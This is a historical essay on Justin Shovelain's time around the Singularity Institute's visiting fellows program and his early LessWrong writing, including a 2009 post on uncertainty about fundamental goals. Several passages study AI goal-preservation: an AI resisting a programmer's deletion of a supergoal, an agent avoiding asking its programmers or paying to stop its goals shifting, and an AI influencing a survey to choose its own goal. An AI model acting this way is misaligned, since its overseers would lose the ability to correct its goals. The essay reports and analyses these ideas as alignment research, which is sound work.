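# Justin Shovelain's Singularity Institute years and first LessWrong writing

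## The visiting fellows program and Shovelain's part in it

Justin Shovelain co-founded Convergence Analysis, a research group on existential risk strategy. According to *Announcing Convergence Analysis*, the group grew out of a collaboration between Shovelain and David Kristoffersson that started in 2017. Shovelain began writing on LessWrong in 2009, as JustinShovelain, when the Singularity Institute was housing volunteers in its visiting fellows program.

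The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was a small Californian nonprofit that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By 2009 its staff worried chiefly about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. They feared an AI that could repeatedly redesign itself to be more intelligent, until it was far more powerful than people and had goals that people would hate. They hoped instead to see what the institute called Friendly AI (FAI), a highly capable AI whose goals are reliably good for people. They mostly wrote papers about the problem and ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit.

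Many of the volunteers came from LessWrong. Cato Unbound's contributor biography, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, introduced Yudkowsky as a research fellow of the institute and a leading member of LessWrong, a group blog on human rationality. Readers there vote on what others write, and these votes determine the karma score of each post, comment and user. Karma could work as encouragement. When the institute advertised for fellows in 2010, people received a surprising amount of karma just for commenting that they had emailed an application.

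### How the program worked

In the summer of 2009, fifteen LessWrong readers moved into a big house in Santa Clara, in the San Francisco Bay Area, with whiteboards and a list of projects. That December the institute opened the house to newcomers year-round. Anna Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* offered room, board and, for those who needed it, airfare, but no other stipend. A second call in May 2010, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, set stays at one week to three months, though some people stayed much longer. The institute estimated that each visitor cost it about $1,000 a month, including flights.

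People could apply by email. Salamon wanted people who could get things done, seriously aspired to rationality and cared about existential risk. Salamon also listed many other qualities that would help, including mathematical brilliance, a legal background and any trait that set the applicant apart from the typical LessWrong reader. Salamon urged people to apply even if they doubted that they were good enough, because missing a capable person would be much worse than reading one more application.

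The projects on offer were much more modest than building an AI. Some were theoretical, on topics including decision theory and anthropic inference. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose. It usually starts from a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the agent can choose the action with the highest expected number. The institute's staff were especially interested in it because they wanted to know how a system could keep rewriting its own source code without changing its overall goal. Anthropic inference is reasoning about what follows from the fact that one exists to observe anything. Other fellows were to write academic papers on AI risk, for instance on how fast an AI might surpass people, or what share of the goal systems that could easily arise would be foreign to human values. Others were to make popular articles and videos, improve the LessWrong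 wiki, or write good LessWrong posts.

The last item on the program's list means that posting on LessWrong counted as work. One two-week visitor recalled that people in the house treated it as a worthwhile use of time, and wrote a post there. If Shovelain was living in the house in December 2009, their post that month, on uncertainty about an agent's fundamental goals, would have fitted the list both by its subject and by appearing on LessWrong.

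One reader of the first call asked why an organisation that wanted to build FAI was recruiting amateurs from a blog instead of hiring from Google, Intel or IBM. The reply was that even those companies set too low a bar for the eventual AI team, which would need people of the calibre of International Math Olympiad winners, and that finding them was a separate job from the fellows' own, which was more loosely defined.

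### Life in the house

The fellows' own accounts best show how loose the program was. A participant in the first summer, commenting under *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, remembered working on the Singularity Summit website and on The Uncertain Future, a tool that lets people put probability distributions on events and calculates what they imply. The participant also worked on papers with Carl Shulman and Nick Tarleton, read a great deal, took trips to San Francisco, played games and argued about strange decision theories.

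Kaj Sotala, a fellow who arrived in early April 2010 and blogged as xuenay, interviewed a housemate, Mike Blume, for *Travel diary, days 38-47*. Blume had been a doctoral student in particle physics at Santa Barbara. Salamon met him at a LessWrong meetup and argued the next day that, with billions of lives at stake, raising the odds of survival by even a tenth of a percent did as much good, on average, as saving millions of people for certain. Blume asked his department for a leave of absence, moved to Santa Clara for the summer of 2009 and was still there the following spring.

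His jobs in between suggest how people there found their roles. He helped with an economics paper and enjoyed it, but concluded that others in the house were much more productive at papers than he was. So he took over the computers, setting up a private network for people working elsewhere and an internal copy of LessWrong where residents could discuss projects. By the time of the interview, he was coding in the sunroom for a startup that collected reviews of popular science books, and he intended to find a software job to pay for the food and housing of two or three full-time interns.

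Blume liked the communal side. Someone would cook a pot of food for ten people, and there was good talk at all hours, though sometimes nobody did the dishes. Sotala had come to prefer the lack of structure, but said several residents had found it hard to adapt to. The house had just started a points system, under which people still picked their own projects but got some guidance about which ones were most valuable. A visitor who spent a month there around the 2010 Summit taught somebody to program in C, helped with a grant application, proofread other people's writing and drafted a paper on AI. Yudkowsky had no part in running the program, but he came to the house that spring because work on a book had stalled and he hoped it would go faster with people watching. On the day Sotala sat with him, he broke his record for words written.

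Blume repeated a comparison of the house to a university, which he credited to Michael Vassar of the institute. He also thought that every strategy he knew of against existential risk amounted to passing the problem to someone or something else. Yudkowsky wanted to pass it to a smarter mind, while the program could pass it to a large, connected group of capable people who would keep thinking about it after the fellows had gone home. Blume thought that starting such a group was one of the program's main purposes.

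By that standard the fellows were pleased. One from the first summer wrote under *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* that they now understood the field of existential risk and AI, where before they had been guessing. This is friendly testimony from someone who had chosen to go, posted under an advertisement, and it concerns what the fellow learned rather than what the program did for the world. Another commenter on the same page asked for a defence of the claim that the institute could be confident of doing any good, and more good than the same resources would do elsewhere. A supporter granted that there was no guarantee, but replied that if one took unfriendly AI seriously, hardly anyone else was working on it even semi-competently. That is a decent reason to work on the problem, but it doesn't do much to show that housing a group of volunteers was the right way to do it.

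### Costs and critics

By the start of 2011 the fellows had left Santa Clara. According to *Where in the world is the SIAI house?*, the program was in temporary quarters until it could find a permanent home, which the institute hoped would be in Berkeley.

In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, interviewed Jasen Murray, who was running the program, and others from the institute. They said the program cost about $15,000 a month but had almost paid for itself in donations. At that rate it would cost $180,000 a year, more than a third of the institute's total spending of roughly $500,000. Fellows were then working on how to model friendliness and on the Fermi paradox (why we see no sign of other civilisations). They were also trying to formalise updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses in advance the best policy for every situation it might meet and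 does not decide again after each observation.

It is unclear whether ordinary fellows were being paid yet. According to one sentence in Karnofsky's notes, all fellows received room, board and $1,500 a month, but according to another almost directly after it, only Murray, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk received the money and the others got just room and board. Murray and Amy Willey, the institute's chief operating officer, later corrected the notes, partly by changing the text itself, so the second sentence may be a correction that someone forgot to reconcile with the first. If so, most fellows were still on the 2009 terms. Murray added that the program in its current form would end in March and that a "Rationality Bootcamp" would follow from June to mid-August.

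In the interview, Karnofsky agreed that unfriendly AI was an existential risk and that FAI, if it came first, would be astronomically good. GiveWell (2010) had taken much the same position on its blog the previous June, calling for serious discussion of AI while judging that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. Karnofsky doubted the team. He saw few accomplishments of the kind that many people attempt and few manage, such as patents or commercially viable inventions, and the publications he saw were in philosophy, which he thought was of questionable relevance. He argued that people with rare insight and unusual rationality should be able to use them to achieve something an outsider could recognise, and that trying to do so would hold them accountable to more than their own intuitions.

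The institute's side conceded much of this. They called it a fair view for an outsider, said they were pushing to publish in academic journals, and attributed their thin record partly to changes of direction. Yudkowsky had been creating a programming language, Flare, but dropped it after deciding that it solved the wrong problem. They also pointed to endorsements from the investor Peter Thiel and from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They did not concede the point about patents and products, because generally useful AI know-how might help somebody build unfriendly AI first. Karnofsky suggested harmless areas like speech recognition and translation, and the two sides did not take the point further.

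Karnofsky's complaint was about the institute as a whole, and a program meant to educate and connect people could succeed on Blume's terms without producing any patents. But the institute had also counted on fellows to produce papers, and in this the program disappointed. A LessWrong commenter who later reviewed a list of the institute's planned papers saw "substantial planning fallacy" about how easily skilled people would make progress on them, through the fellows program and by other means. Versions of many were eventually written, after long delays. One, on containing a superintelligence, was accepted at a conference that the organisers then cancelled.

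### The evidence about Shovelain

None of the fellows or staff quoted so far gives Shovelain's full name. Four small pieces of evidence, of uneven quality, suggest that Shovelain took part.

In a LessWrong profile, Shovelain writes of having worked "over the last sixteen years" with MIRI, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), the EA Global conferences and Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm. The newest post listed there dates from May 2025, and counting back sixteen years gives 2009. CFAR and EA Global did not exist yet, so if the count is right, Shovelain could have started only with MIRI, then still the Singularity Institute, or Founders Fund. But Shovelain could have written the sentence some years before the newest post, which would move the start earlier, and the sixteen years also cover other work, such as teaching and fundraising. Shovelain does not mention the fellows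 program in the profile, but lists degrees in computer science, mathematics and physics, all subjects that the 2010 call named as a plus.

*All of JustinShovelain's Comments + Replies* contains two more hints. When Shovelain offered to write an explanation of updateless decision theory, the user Will Newsome wanted one only if it was at least as clear as the explanation Shovelain had already given "in person". So the two had met and discussed a subject that fellows worked on. They may not have met as residents, since the institute also held LessWrong meetups at the Santa Clara house.

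The other reply has a closer tie to the institute. Shovelain ran a poll on whether LessWrong readers had older siblings, and the user steven0461 explained that it was meant to check a pattern "which we also found in SIAI-associated people". Because steven0461 knew the poll's purpose and wrote "we", it sounds like the two were working together, or at least talking a lot, though "we" might not include Shovelain.

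Blume told Sotala that when he first came to Santa Clara, the house had a car with a manual gearbox that only Salamon could handle, and that "Justin had a license" when, as far as he remembered, no one else did. Blume arrived in the summer of 2009, so a Justin was living there by then, or at least was around often enough for his housemates to consider him as a driver. Blume gives no surname, but the house held about fifteen people, and a second Justin in the same small circle that year is unlikely.

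Together, these make it likely that Shovelain was in the house in the summer of 2009, though this inference depends mostly on a first name. The public record does not establish Shovelain's dates at the institute, their title or their projects, or whether they were still in Santa Clara that December. They could have been a visiting fellow, an employee or a friend of the house on a long stay. The institute published biographies of its 2009 summer fellows, including the one of Blume that Sotala quoted, and an entry there for Shovelain would at least settle their title.

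## The December 2009 post on uncertainty about fundamental goals

Shovelain published *Intuitive supergoal uncertainty* on LessWrong on 4 December 2009. They wanted to know why people often feel that even their most fundamental goals are somehow uncertain.

The word "supergoal" comes from Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. A supergoal is something a mind treats as valuable in itself. A subgoal is worth pursuing only because the mind predicts it will lead to something else, as a commuter opens the car door to drive to work, and drives to work to earn money. In chess, capturing pieces is a subgoal and winning is the supergoal. Yudkowsky had made the same distinction in a mailing-list message, *Re: ethics is knowable* (2001), adding that one can always view a well-designed goal system as having no subgoals, only individual decisions that aim at the supergoals.

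Shovelain chose the word "supergoal" to talk about top-level goals without implying that these take the form of a utility function. They also apologised to Yudkowsky for reviving the vocabulary of an old document that Shovelain was fond of. Yudkowsky had designed the term for AIs. He thought there was no clear level at which to find supergoals in people, since one could identify them with stated philosophy, with emotions, or with pleasure and pain.

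### The model

In Shovelain's model, an agent is uncertain about its goals if it has weights spread over a set of possible goals and a mechanism that can shift the weights. The agent needs the weights to choose coherently between actions that serve different goals. Shovelain argued that if nothing could shift the weights, the agent would really have only one goal.

Suppose goal i has weight wᵢ and utility function Uᵢ, and the agent maximises the expected value of U = Σ wᵢUᵢ. If the weights never change, U is an ordinary utility function. An agent that is 60% sure of one goal and 40% sure of another then makes the same choices as an agent that is certain it wants a 60–40 mixture of the two, so calling the first agent "uncertain" adds nothing to a description of its behaviour.

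Shovelain gave no numbers, but an example shows the effect of letting the weights change. Let goal A have weight 0.6 and goal B weight 0.4. Action 1 scores 10 on A and 0 on B, while action 2 scores 0 on A and 12 on B. With fixed weights, action 1 is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and action 2 is worth 0.4 × 12 = 4.8, so the agent takes action 1.

Suppose the agent can find out which goal is right before it acts. With probability 0.6 it learns that A is right and takes action 1 for a score of 10. With probability 0.4 it learns that B is right and takes action 2 for a score of 12. Its expected score is 6 + 4.8 = 10.8, which is 4.8 more than it expects without the answer. Even an adviser who is right nine times in ten would raise its expected score by 3.72. The agent that simply wants the mixture would gain nothing from the answer, because it has nothing to find out. Yudkowsky had made the same point in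 words, saying that an AI that is unsure of its supergoals has a reason to resolve the doubt and to avoid anything that would cut it off from further information.

All of this assumes that a point on goal A is worth the same as a point on goal B, but utility functions have no natural unit. Doubling all of B's scores doesn't change the behavior of an agent that cares only about B, but it makes the agent with fixed weights of 0.6 and 0.4 switch to action 2, which is now worth 9.6 against 6. Shovelain saw that an agent needs weights to compare goals, but did not discuss how to put the goals on a common scale.

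Philosophers study a close relative of this problem as moral uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* covers doubt about moral principles themselves. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) discusses the counterpart of the weighted sum, a theory called Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness. The theory treats doubt about morality the way expected value theory treats doubt about facts, and it inherits that theory's problem of fanaticism, in which a very unlikely possibility with enormous stakes dominates the decision. In the example above, a third goal with a weight of 0.001 would outweigh both others if it gave some action a score of a million.

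### Learning and drift

Shovelain required a mechanism that changes the weights but put no conditions on it, so even a head injury that changed them would qualify. Eight years earlier, Yudkowsky had warned that a system that attaches adjustable "probabilities" to its supergoals has the same structure as one that has several goals with adjustable strengths. Calling those strengths probabilities doesn't make the system uncertain about its goals. To be uncertain, an AI has to treat its current goals as possibly mistaken hypotheses about something outside itself.

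Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, offers a more formal way to tell the two apart. Armstrong's agent also maximises a weighted sum of utilities, but the weight on each utility function u is the probability that u is correct, written P(C(u)), and this can differ from one possible world to another. Armstrong then asks that, for every u and every action a,

E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u)).

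The agent may expect its weights to change, but it can't expect its actions to move them in a particular direction. Armstrong calls this "conservation of expected ethics", by analogy with the rule that someone who already knows what they will believe tomorrow should believe it today.

Asking which goal is right passes the test. The weight on A goes to 1 with probability 0.6 and to 0 with probability 0.4, so on average it stays at 0.6. Suppose instead the agent foresees its weights shifting to 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B for reasons unrelated to which goal is right. Its future self would then take action 2, worth 4.8 by its current weights, rather than an action worth 6. The agent would therefore sacrifice up to 1.2 in value to prevent the shift.

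An agent may also avoid hearing a true answer. In Armstrong's example, an agent is split evenly between valuing cakes and valuing deaths, and can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It has worked out that its programmers will say cake is right if it asks. If it asks, it will bake the cake and score 1. If it doesn't, it will keep its even split, cause three deaths and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. The fault is that the agent can predict the answer but hasn't adjusted its weights to match. Armstrong later tightens the condition so that it holds given any fact, because an agent could still avoid learning, for example, that whichever goal is harder to satisfy is the right one. Learning this would favour neither cake nor death on average, but it would lower the agent's expected score.

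### Shovelain's explanations

Shovelain listed fourteen possible causes of the feeling of uncertainty about fundamental goals, and then "something else entirely". Fewer than half are clearly cases of learning. This is only a limited problem, because Shovelain was asking what causes the feeling, which can come from things other than uncertainty. But the model at the top of the post covers both learning and drift, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

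The easiest case is ordinary doubt about plans. People don't know which course of action is best, and they change their minds as they gather evidence or think longer. What they learn this way is mostly about subgoals.

Several explanations concern poor self-knowledge. What people say they want doesn't quite match what they want, and their past behaviour gives them conflicting evidence. In these cases, the weights are guesses about a goal the person already has, and they shift as the person learns more about themselves. Someone who is consistently wrong about what their actions will achieve can also look like someone with a different goal. In some circumstances, different goals can produce the same behaviour. If a person keeps putting off their supergoal to become better able to achieve it, it's hard for others, or even the person, to tell what the supergoal was.

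One explanation, which Shovelain thought unlikely, is that there really is a way to decide between supergoals, perhaps even a meaning of life that would convince any sufficiently intelligent mind. This fits the idea of uncertainty best, because there would be something to be right about, and asking would be worth as much as it is in the example. Shovelain thought it more likely that people are mistaken. Society coordinates behaviour with rules that seem to assume an absolute standard, and religions often assert one, so even unbelievers half suspect that "should" applies to their deepest goals. They might search for an answer just as eagerly, even though none exists.

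Shovelain also suggested that people, "including some part of me", might want to look unsure of their goals and open to persuasion for strategic reasons. In that case, they would only be pretending to change the weights they give their goals.

Goals may also change, as when people grow up, gain status or become parents. If someone foresees a change that doesn't reflect anything they would count as learning, it is drift, and their present goals give them a reason to resist it. Shovelain separately listed the discovery of goals, giving as examples that they had come to enjoy trying new foods and, once they knew some, computer science. These examples are harder to classify, because Shovelain may have discovered an existing taste or acquired a new one. The simplest reading is that they had always wanted to enjoy life and learned what was enjoyable, which requires no uncertainty about supergoals.

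People's preferences may also be too incoherent for any simple utility function to describe. Shovelain cited circular preferences, Allais's paradox (a pattern of choices between gambles that breaks the rules of expected utility) and hyperbolic discounting, in which people prefer a larger, later reward until the smaller one is close. One could approximate such a person with a distribution over goals, perhaps weighted by how often they meet each situation, though Shovelain called this idea ugly. The weights would then change whenever the situation did. A hyperbolic discounter who expects such a change by evening might lock away a credit card in the morning to guard against it.

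In the oddest proposal, each part of a mind has its own function, and the whole can't fully predict what each part will do. A part that is good enough at optimising may gain more influence over decisions. Shovelain counted this as a shift of weight between supergoals, and wondered whether the idea could give supergoals to everything "from pure expectation maximizers to rocks". This looks like the plainest case of drift on the list, because the mind as a whole learns nothing about what it should want when one part takes over.

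Unclear definitions don't fit either description. Suppose an agent that wants to maximise paperclips learns quantum mechanics. It now has to decide whether a paperclip in a superposition of states counts once or many times. The physics doesn't settle this, so the agent has to extend its goal, and it isn't obvious that there is one correct way to do so. The agent may also need a way to compare two infinite heaps of paperclips. Someone's goals may likewise depend on whether they count their irrational impulses as part of themselves. Shovelain also allowed that "supergoal" might be the wrong concept, and that the uncertainty might come from applying it where it doesn't fit.

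### What readers made of it

The post received 11 points and 27 comments, but only four comments by people other than Shovelain discussed its content. The top comment, with 10 points, was by Mitchell Porter, who called it "a total digression". Porter proposed working out the supergoal of C. elegans, a worm with about 300 neurons, all of which biologists had mapped. He argued that if nobody could design an AI that was Friendly to the worm, nobody could design one that was Friendly to people. Yudkowsky replied that, as far as he knew, researchers had mapped the connections but had not managed to simulate the behaviour. The user wedrifid doubted that a worm would have any use for a supergoal in its nervous system, and noted that somebody would have to decide how much weight to give to goals that are only implicit. Shovelain's attempt to find supergoals in people would require the same decision.

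Psychohistorian found the post "incredibly dense and convoluted", could not tell what it was about, and asked for a definition of supergoal uncertainty. Jack thought it might contain interesting ideas but objected to the vocabulary, especially "reifications". Shovelain answered that the word came from computer science, where it means making an implicit thing explicit enough to manipulate. Shovelain also said that they had written more words in proofs than in everything else combined, and promised to pay more attention to how words are normally used.

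Shovelain mostly accepted criticism that the post was unclear. Three LessWrong readers had seen a draft and found it obscure and dense, but understandable and interesting. Shovelain admitted trying to fit too much into one post, and perhaps rushing to finish an uncomfortable writing task. Shovelain also compared making the list to classifying animals before taxonomies existed, and did not claim it was systematic.

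Shovelain also gave Psychohistorian a reason to care about the subject by asking whether anyone who wants to verify that an AI is provably Friendly has to consider uncertainty about fundamental goals. Shovelain didn't argue for this, but Yudkowsky's book does. In the book's example, an AI is certain of three supergoals and a programmer wants to delete the third. The AI resists because it predicts that its future self would fulfil only two of its three current goals. An AI that regards its goals as an imperfect description of Friendliness could take the programmer's correction as information. Shovelain's model would need to include the condition that the AI regards its goals this way before it could help anyone verify an AI.

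RHollerith defended the post and had found the definition clear on first reading. But RHollerith had a mathematical background and had run out of time after five paragraphs, before reaching most of the list. One sentence had taken some thought, and RHollerith was "72% confident" that it meant moral realism (the view that there are objective moral facts) is an illusion that society pulls even unbelievers towards.

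The figure drew fifteen comments, more than half of the thread. Cyan asked whether two significant figures were justified. RHollerith answered that a probability isn't a measurement of length, and that rounding to one digit would leave writers with only nine numbers to choose from. Cyan then recommended stating a range, such as 50% to 90%, to show how easily new evidence could move the estimate, and attributed the advice to the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Peter de Blanc and Yudkowsky doubted that Jaynes would have said so. Yudkowsky granted that it makes sense to talk about the probability of one's own future estimates. Shovelain's model needs something close to this to describe how weights move between goals, but nobody made the connection. RHollerith had pointed out that Shovelain could settle the original question in ten seconds. Shovelain did so and confirmed the reading, but declined to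 call moral realism an illusion outright, though they would be very surprised if it weren't one.

### The promised sequel

In a postscript, Shovelain said they might soon write about how supergoal uncertainty affects decisions, including its implications for utility functions with an upper or lower limit and for negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering. They also had "a vague wisp of an idea" for combining parts of the list with updateless decision theory. When they later offered to explain that theory on LessWrong, Shovelain described the explanation as possible preparation for "additional decision theory" posts, so they were still planning something of the kind.

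The sequel does not seem to have appeared. None of the twenty posts that Shovelain published or co-wrote on LessWrong between June 2015 and November 2023 is recognisably the promised one, though something from the years in between could have answered part of the question. In the nearest, *Updating Utility Functions* (May 2022), Joar Skalse and Shovelain asked how to build an AI that tries to clarify its goal but resists being moved away from it. Shovelain had the idea that prompted the post, and Skalse did most of the writing. They proposed defining a process that would produce better and better guesses at a utility function, and having the AI maximise whatever the guesses converge on. The process could be a group of simulated human brains deliberating about what people want. The AI would only have to reason about where the process would end up, without running it.

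Skalse and Shovelain don't mention the 2009 post, but they supply the target it lacked, something the AI's changing goals can be right or wrong about. They also run into Armstrong's problem, which they leave unsolved. If the process has to request new facts from the world, such as survey results, the AI could influence the survey and so help choose its own goal.

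## Shorter writing: coffee, a sibling poll and comments on AI

Another early post, *Coffee*, is a few paragraphs long and much easier to follow than the one on supergoals. Shovelain thought people should decide whether to drink coffee based on the task, rather than always or never drinking it.

They wrote that caffeine improves short-term memory and control of attention. It also narrows focus, making it easier for people to recall things related to what they are already thinking about and harder to recall anything else. People on caffeine recall more in the short term, including more false memories. Caffeine also impairs long-term memory and slows the growth of new neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in learning. So Shovelain recommended it for short, focused performance, such as an exam, and advised against it for broad creativity or long-term learning.

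Shovelain called the evidence clear at the start of the post, but by the end was unsure because the issue seemed so convoluted. The ending is fairer, since their list of effects includes both worse long-term memory and better "memory retention and retrieval". They also admitted that someone who is more alert might form better memories, in which case coffee could help with long-term learning.

The claim about the hippocampus matches *Inhibitory effects of caffeine on hippocampal neurogenesis and function* (2007). In that experiment, long-term consumption of a low dose slowed hippocampus-dependent learning and impaired long-term memory, and four weeks of caffeine reduced the growth of new neurons. Dolan (2010) reported a similar reduction in *Moderate doses of caffeine suppress neurogenesis in the hippocampus*, after seven days at doses equivalent to five to seven cups of coffee. Implausibly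 high doses temporarily increased the growth of new neurons.

These experiments tested steady use, whereas Shovelain's advice was about when to have a cup. They are a reason to avoid drinking a lot of coffee every day, but they don't show that one cup before an evening of study makes the material harder to remember. One reader asked him to estimate how the effects varied with dose, and noted that some might be hard to demonstrate at moderate doses, or in humans rather than rats.

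In *How does long-term use of caffeine affect productivity?*, a LessWrong user later cited Shovelain's summary and asked whether its conclusion still held after accounting for tolerance and withdrawal. The replies included a study in which regular users who took caffeine avoided headaches and lowered alertness, but were no more alert than non-users who took a placebo. If that is right, a daily drinker's morning cup mostly relieves withdrawal. This supports Shovelain's advice to use coffee selectively, though Shovelain hadn't given this reason. One commenter said they would pay roughly nothing for a conclusive answer because they enjoyed tea too much to give it up.

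Shovelain's interest in "cognitive enhancement", which the JustinShovelain profile lists among their past work, extended beyond coffee. In a comment older than the supergoal post, they recommended several free programs for testing and training the mind. One was Brain Workshop, which runs an exercise called dual n-back. The player follows two streams at once, such as positions and sounds, and signals when either matches what came a set number of steps earlier. Shovelain felt that regular use of the programs had improved their ability to monitor their own thinking. The user gwern seconded Brain Workshop because dual n-back was one of the few exercises with any research suggesting that the gains carry over to other tasks. Shovelain's impression is weak evidence of such a carry-over, since they had no comparison and people expect to improve at things they practise.

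### The sibling poll

In March 2010, Shovelain asked readers of LessWrong's *Open Thread* (2010) whether they had older siblings. LessWrong had no polling feature, so Shovelain posted a comment for each answer and asked people to vote up the one that applied. Shovelain also posted a comment labelled "karma balance" for people to vote down, so as not to gain karma from the poll.

When steven0461 looked at the results, 6 people had older siblings and 19 had only younger ones. If both answers were equally likely, the chance of 6 or fewer out of 25 would be

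Σ C(25, k) / 2²⁵ for k = 0 to 6 = 245,506 / 33,554,432 ≈ 0.7%.

An even split is also a generous assumption. Every family with at least two children has one oldest child and at least one younger child, so across such families in the general population, younger siblings should be at least as common as oldest children. In families with three children, there are twice as many younger siblings as oldest children.

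But the 0.7% only rules out luck. Firstborn readers may have been more eager to answer a question about being firstborn. People could also see the running totals before voting and could vote for more than one answer. The same month, in the *Spring 2010 Meta Thread* (2010), the user jimrandomh announced plans for a proper polling feature with optional anonymous voting.

steven0461 gave no figures for the similar pattern among people associated with the Singularity Institute. The two groups also overlapped, so some of the same people may have counted twice. steven0461 knew of claims that oldest children have slightly higher IQs and do better at creative science, but was still "stumped for an explanation".

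Larger surveys found the same pattern. In one survey of LessWrong readers, 76% of the 453 people with exactly one sibling were the older child. Half of the 240 people with two siblings were the oldest, compared with an expected third, as were 45% of the 120 with three siblings, compared with an expected quarter. Overall, about 63% of respondents with siblings were the oldest. The figure in Shovelain's poll was 76%, but with only 25 people the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way, so the two results are compatible.

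Scott Alexander found much the same among readers of his blog Slate Star Codex, which shares many readers with LessWrong. In Astral Codex Ten's *Birth Order Effects*, he recalled that about 72% of the 2018 survey's respondents with one sibling were the older child. Slate Star Codex's *Fight Me, Psychologists* reported that 48.2% of the 765 respondents from four-child families were the oldest, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Comparing people from families of the same size matters because a blog whose readers came from groups with larger families would have more later-born readers for that reason alone.

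The result surprised Alexander because many studies had found no major personality differences between firstborn and later-born children. Slate Star Codex's *Age Gaps And Birth Order Effects* (2019) considered several explanations, including that pregnancy depletes a mother's nutrients, which may take years to recover. Alexander proposed using the age gap between siblings to tell the explanations apart. If depletion is the cause, a child born ten years after the first should be much less affected than one born a year after. Shovelain's small poll had picked up a real pattern among readers of these sites, but neither the poll nor the surveys could establish its cause.

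### Truth, usefulness and the cost of thinking

JustinShovelain's oldest comments date from before December 2009, and some may predate the fellows program that began that June, so they aren't evidence of what its members worked on. The first few concern people's bias towards things that resemble their own names. Shovelain asked whether this was only the exposure effect, a liking for whatever is familiar, and whether people also prefer towns that resemble their parents' names. Alexander referred Shovelain to a paper titled "Name Letter Preferences Are Not Merely Mere Exposure". Shovelain also argued that a quick rule of thumb may be best when the options differ only slightly, because the effort of working out the right answer can outweigh the gain.

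Shovelain used the same idea when the user pwno asked whether true theories are just the useful ones. Shovelain defined a theory's truthfulness as the probability reached by updating an appropriate prior (a probability assigned before seeing the evidence) on the evidence, and said that usefulness also depended on the resources needed to calculate the theory's predictions and on side effects, such as psychological ones. An engineer designing a bridge uses Newton's physics even though Einstein's is more accurate, because Newton's is much easier to calculate with and the difference in accuracy is too small to matter.

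jimrandomh objected that Shovelain had left out the most important factor, the value of the predictions themselves. Two theories could be equally probable and equally easy to use, but one might predict epidemics and the other the pattern of cracks in a particular pavement. To measure usefulness, one has to know what decisions a theory will inform, but to judge its truth one doesn't. jimrandomh concluded that neither is a special case of the other. Shovelain answered that the definition was a temporary one, made for the purpose of relating truth to usefulness. That explains why they left so much out, but the objection still stands.

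Between the sibling poll and the summer of 2010, Shovelain discussed whether people should share ideas they have only just had. Shovelain agreed that trusting such ideas is risky, but thought sharing them could attract help in testing them. Shovelain also thought people needed a quick estimate of how much weight a new idea deserves, so that they could judge whether it was worth thinking about. The user Erik pointed out that solutions to hard puzzles can be safe to trust at once, because they are much easier to check than to find. AdeleneDawner warned that new ideas are often wrong because their inventor has temporarily forgotten something relevant.

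### When disagreement helps a group

By March 2010 Shovelain had also joined a discussion about how a community should divide its thinking. Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory, argued in *Individual vs. Group Epistemic Rationality* that a group can benefit when some members are more or less confident than the evidence warrants. Overconfident people work on applying an idea, and excessively sceptical people look for its flaws. Everyone shares the benefits of this work, so people whose confidence matches the evidence have too little reason to do it.

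Dai gave an example in which 100 people each think an idea is 99% likely to be true. Finding a flaw, if there is one, costs one person $1 and is worth $10 to each of them. If the search costs $1 even when there is no flaw, a person who looks expects a private benefit of 0.01 × $10 = $0.10, so nobody looks, even though the group's expected benefit is $10. Someone who wrongly thinks the idea is only 80% likely to be true expects a benefit of 0.2 × $10 = $2, and so looks for a flaw.

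Several readers thought Dai was describing a failure to coordinate. In *Individual vs. Group Epistemic Rationality*, wedrifid argued that a rational agent could do anything useful that an irrational one does by mistake. Others suggested rolling dice or taking turns to decide who should look for flaws. Dai had assumed that the group couldn't easily enforce any such arrangement.

Shovelain cited "The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity", a paper that models the costs and benefits of independent work and temporary disagreement. JenniferRM, who had read it, explained its example. An early study concluded that bacteria don't cause stomach ulcers. The study was fairly thorough but missed some details, and other researchers saw little point in checking a result that seemed likely to be right. For decades, people suffered from ulcers that antibiotics could have cured.

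According to JenniferRM, the paper's model compares communities where everyone hears about everyone else's results with communities where researchers have few connections. The well-connected communities agree sooner but are more likely to agree on something false. This helps Dai's case, because researchers who have seen different results can disagree without any of them misjudging their own evidence. JenniferRM added that isolation is no reason for researchers to congratulate themselves, since most of them will only confirm what the others already assumed.

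### AI goals and strange machines

Shovelain's comments on AI goals from the same winter are more closely related to the supergoal post. Stuart Armstrong, whose later work on changing goals is also relevant to that post, had proposed a simple way to make an AI safe. Shovelain asked what would stop the AI from immediately rewriting itself to care only about people's current utility function. If the AI's present goals give enough weight to what people want today, it could judge removing its other goals to be an excellent choice, and it could do so without changing the people.

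Shovelain also asked why one should worry more about a calculation error by an AI with unlimited ability to examine itself than about an error in the human argument for constraining it. If the argument is correct, the AI could work it out and follow it. This assumes that the AI wants what the argument's author wants, which is the hard part to achieve. Shovelain then asked whether Armstrong would be less confident the next time a simple hack seemed to work. Armstrong, who had counted on commenters to refine the proposal, replied "Slightly" and promised to do more of that work alone in future.

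A more technical thread, active in August 2010 under Dai's *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, was about the universal prior. This rule gives each hypothesis a starting probability based on the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it, favoring shorter programs. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. No ordinary program can do this, so a prior that considers only programs gives the oracle a probability of zero. A person would consider such a device extremely unlikely, but enough evidence could still persuade them that it existed.

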